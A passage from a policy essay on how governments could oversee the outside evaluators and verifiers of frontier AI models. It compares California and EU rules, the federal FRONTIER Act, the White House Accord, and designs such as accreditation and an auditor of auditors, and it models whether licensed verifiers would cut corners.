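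The registry may also miss many evaluators of safety cases. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law", and AB 1405 also regulates covered audits. A test of whether a safeguard lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests isn't obviously an audit of legal compliance. It might count as one if the developer had promised that safeguard in its published safety framework, because California already requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks.

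The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or unless they searched early and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody qualified, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers send any reports from outside evaluators to the European Commission's AI Office with their own report on the model.

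The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, and it can test the developer's model or appoint independent experts to do so. It has no equivalent powers over the evaluator, so it would have to seek the evaluator's evidence through the developer, which may not have it. SecureBio, for instance, gives developers only summary scores.

Under the same Act, certain high-risk systems, including some biometric ones, need approval from a "notified body", a private organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body must give that authority all relevant documentation on request, including what it received from the developer. EU lawmakers therefore gave authorities the power to inspect the work of assessors for some face recognition systems, but not the work of evaluators for the most capable models. This omission doesn't reflect a general reluctance to regulate auditors, because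 the EU's rules for auditing online platforms regulate auditors' methods in detail.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Congress could replace or extend the state laws. The most developed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and provides for two outside checks.

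The first is an annual audit of whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. It applies to companies that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also need an assessment by a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate, which is closer to the question a safety case addresses.

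Under the bill's unusual definition of adequacy, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. An IVO would have to estimate those benefits, which tests of safeguards don't measure. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His members would bear the cost of audits, but he is right that nobody can inspect an evaluator's work without agreed standards for it.

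As it stood in July, the bill would also have overridden state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary named Illinois SB 315 and frontier AI laws in California and New York among the laws it would displace. The essay also notes that the override did not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, states would still lose their own rules, with no federal duties to replace them.

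On 19 November, Trahan announced an updated version of the bill in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would set a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive. Her office had still not released the promised full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

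A federal floor would also create a difficulty, because someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois requires an audit of compliance, while the federal bill would add an assessment of adequacy for the largest developers. If Illinois later gave its officials the power to inspect auditors' files, a developer could argue that this burdens auditors without better protecting the public. A sentence in the federal bill allowing states to inspect evaluators would prevent that dispute.

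The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it going to House committees on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but two of the three speakers at the December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement.

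Other federal proposals would go further in overriding the states. Before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it included a three-year restriction on state laws. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and receive their audits, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. State attorneys general could choose to receive them too. IVOs would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would remove one reason to be careful.

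President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and in March 2026 the White House sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard in a published framework. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to erase state laws.

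Compulsory audits have more support than any particular bill. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits and a federal floor. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Neither position settles who would check the auditors.

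### The White House Accord

Until Congress acts, the main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to the Associated Press, the accord also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

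The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory that dismissed its evaluator after a bad report would break a public promise, which might embarrass it in front of customers and investors, but leaving the accord would break no law. The accord also binds only the companies, so it gives an inspector no right to see an evaluator's file unless the evaluator's contract provides for inspection.

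### Designs for overseeing evaluators

Researchers and advocates have proposed several kinds of oversight. For each, the table shows how an overseer could obtain an evaluator's file and when someone would be likely to read it.

| Design | How the overseer gets the file | When someone reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of auditors | Evaluators agree to hand over files when they register | Regularly, for a sample of files |
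| Accreditation | Evaluators open files to earn and keep their accreditation | At the first assessment and at periodic reviews |
| Licensed verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | Reports arrive routinely; files only if regulations require it | Probably after a verified model fails |
| Direct public evaluation | The government already has the file | When a legislature or public watchdog asks |

Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would come closest to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors choose which audits they review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) gives the PCAOB this power. An accounting firm that wants to audit American public companies must register with the PCAOB and consent in its application to produce documents on request. The Act also keeps what inspectors collect confidential, which makes it easier for firms to hand over sensitive documents.

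A law for AI would need both provisions and a third. Evaluators often sign contracts promising developers not to share what they see, so the law would have to let them give their files to the inspector anyway. It should also cover evidence that stays at the developer's offices, because a developer could otherwise defeat an inspection by never letting the evaluator take anything away.

The inspector would need its own biologists and security specialists, whom evaluators and developers are already trying to hire. It would also need a standard to inspect against. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviews people who do this work, one of whom says she has to define good performance with the client every time. An inspector could still check whether an evaluator followed its own plan, since the biology file's own figures showed that it failed. But it would struggle to fault an evaluator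 whose plan was too weak.

Accreditation is an older and cheaper model. An accreditor decides whether an organisation is competent to do a type of work, then checks periodically that it still is. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17011, accreditors can use techniques such as reviewing files and watching assessors at work. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first because clients can't tell which evaluators are capable.

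An accreditor can open an evaluator's files, but it does so to judge the organisation as a whole. It may check a few files, find the method sound and renew the accreditation without seeing a file that contains an error, such as a random seed that somebody forgot to change. Evaluators also usually pay their accreditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as a developer paying its evaluator. The PCAOB avoids much of this problem because American law funds it mainly through a levy on public companies.

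Fathom's proposal for competing, government-licensed verifiers resembles one that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made in 2023. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. In a press release, Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for adopting the idea. According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark's verifiers could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while Fathom's could do little except refuse certification and lose the client.

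The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for obtaining a licence. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and procedure for correcting faults. The Commerce Department would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and could consult expert panels. After licensing a verifier, the department would receive its assessment reports. The bill's list of required regulations covers conflicts of interest, minimum requirements for assessments and the secure handling of reports, but not inspection of the verifier's working papers. However, the bill allows any other rule "reasonably necessary" for oversight, so the department could require those papers.

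For the most sensitive work, a government could do the evaluation itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute already does with some models. This would suit the unguarded answers in the biology file, since a public laboratory with security clearances could store instructions for a pathogen more safely than a small non-profit. A government evaluator also doesn't depend on the developer for payment. But it can still lack access, as the institute did when it could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

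A government evaluator needs an inspector too, since it might favour a company the president likes, or hurry because ministers want an announcement. Public auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office have broad rights to agencies' records, but few of their staff could judge an AI model's answer about virology. Governments could lend them specialists for each inspection. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also questioned at the December panel whether federal agencies have the expertise to oversee AI at all.

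### Whether competing verifiers would be lenient

Scholl objects that competing verifiers would put speed and cost ahead of safety. He cites as precedents the credit rating agencies that were lenient before the 2008 crash and FTX's accountants, who were fined $745,000.

He also doubts that customers would correct the problem. People who buy a building usually want a strict fire code, because they would lose the building in a fire. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, because it leaves the developer free to concentrate on features and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

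The strongest reply from supporters of licensing is that verifiers, unlike the rating agencies, would lose their place in the market if they failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The verifier can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. Fathom argues that this makes verifiers answer for real-world results and lets them improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. The largest developers would also have to undergo assessment, so they couldn't escape a strict verifier by opting out of the system.

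This reply answers much of the objection, because Scholl's examples involve firms that faced weak penalties. But it relies on failures becoming visible, and catastrophic failures should be rare even when verifiers are careless. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $20 million in future profits, and the verifier could save $2 million a year by skipping tests. If skipping them adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a failure that loses it the licence, its expected loss is only $400,000 a year, so a verifier that cared only about money would skip the tests.

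Regular inspection of a verifier's files can deter carelessness with a penalty much smaller than the loss of a licence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the skipped tests leave 5 of the verifier's 40 files without enough evidence. An inspector who opens 8 files at random, and notices missing evidence half the time, has a 42% chance of catching at least one of the 5. If that led to a suspension costing the verifier $5 million, its expected loss would be $2.1 million, slightly more than it saved.

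The bill's revocation rule could also end the business of a verifier that had sufficient evidence but was unlucky, because the verifier must show that it had already found the weakness. To protect itself, a verifier might list every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make the serious ones hard for a developer to find. The rule wouldn't apply to a verifier that signed without evidence as long as the model stayed safe. Other grounds in the bill could apply, such as departing from the approved plan in a way that materially impairs the verifier's work, but someone would have to read the verifier's file to discover this.

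Fathom wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. In its press release, it applies this to gaps in developers' safeguards, and the same reasoning supports checking verifiers' evidence before a model fails.

California could probably start inspecting evaluators' files without a new statute. Under SB 813, its agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs by January 2028 and must consider "failure to maintain adequate documentation" as one ground. The agency can't judge whether documentation is adequate without looking at it, so it could require IVOs to produce evaluation files on request as a condition of designation, and select some files at random. Designation is voluntary, so an evaluator that disliked this could decline to become an IVO. But SB 813 makes an audit done under the state's standards relevant evidence in a lawsuit, and a court would have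 more reason to trust an audit from an evaluator whose files the state can inspect.
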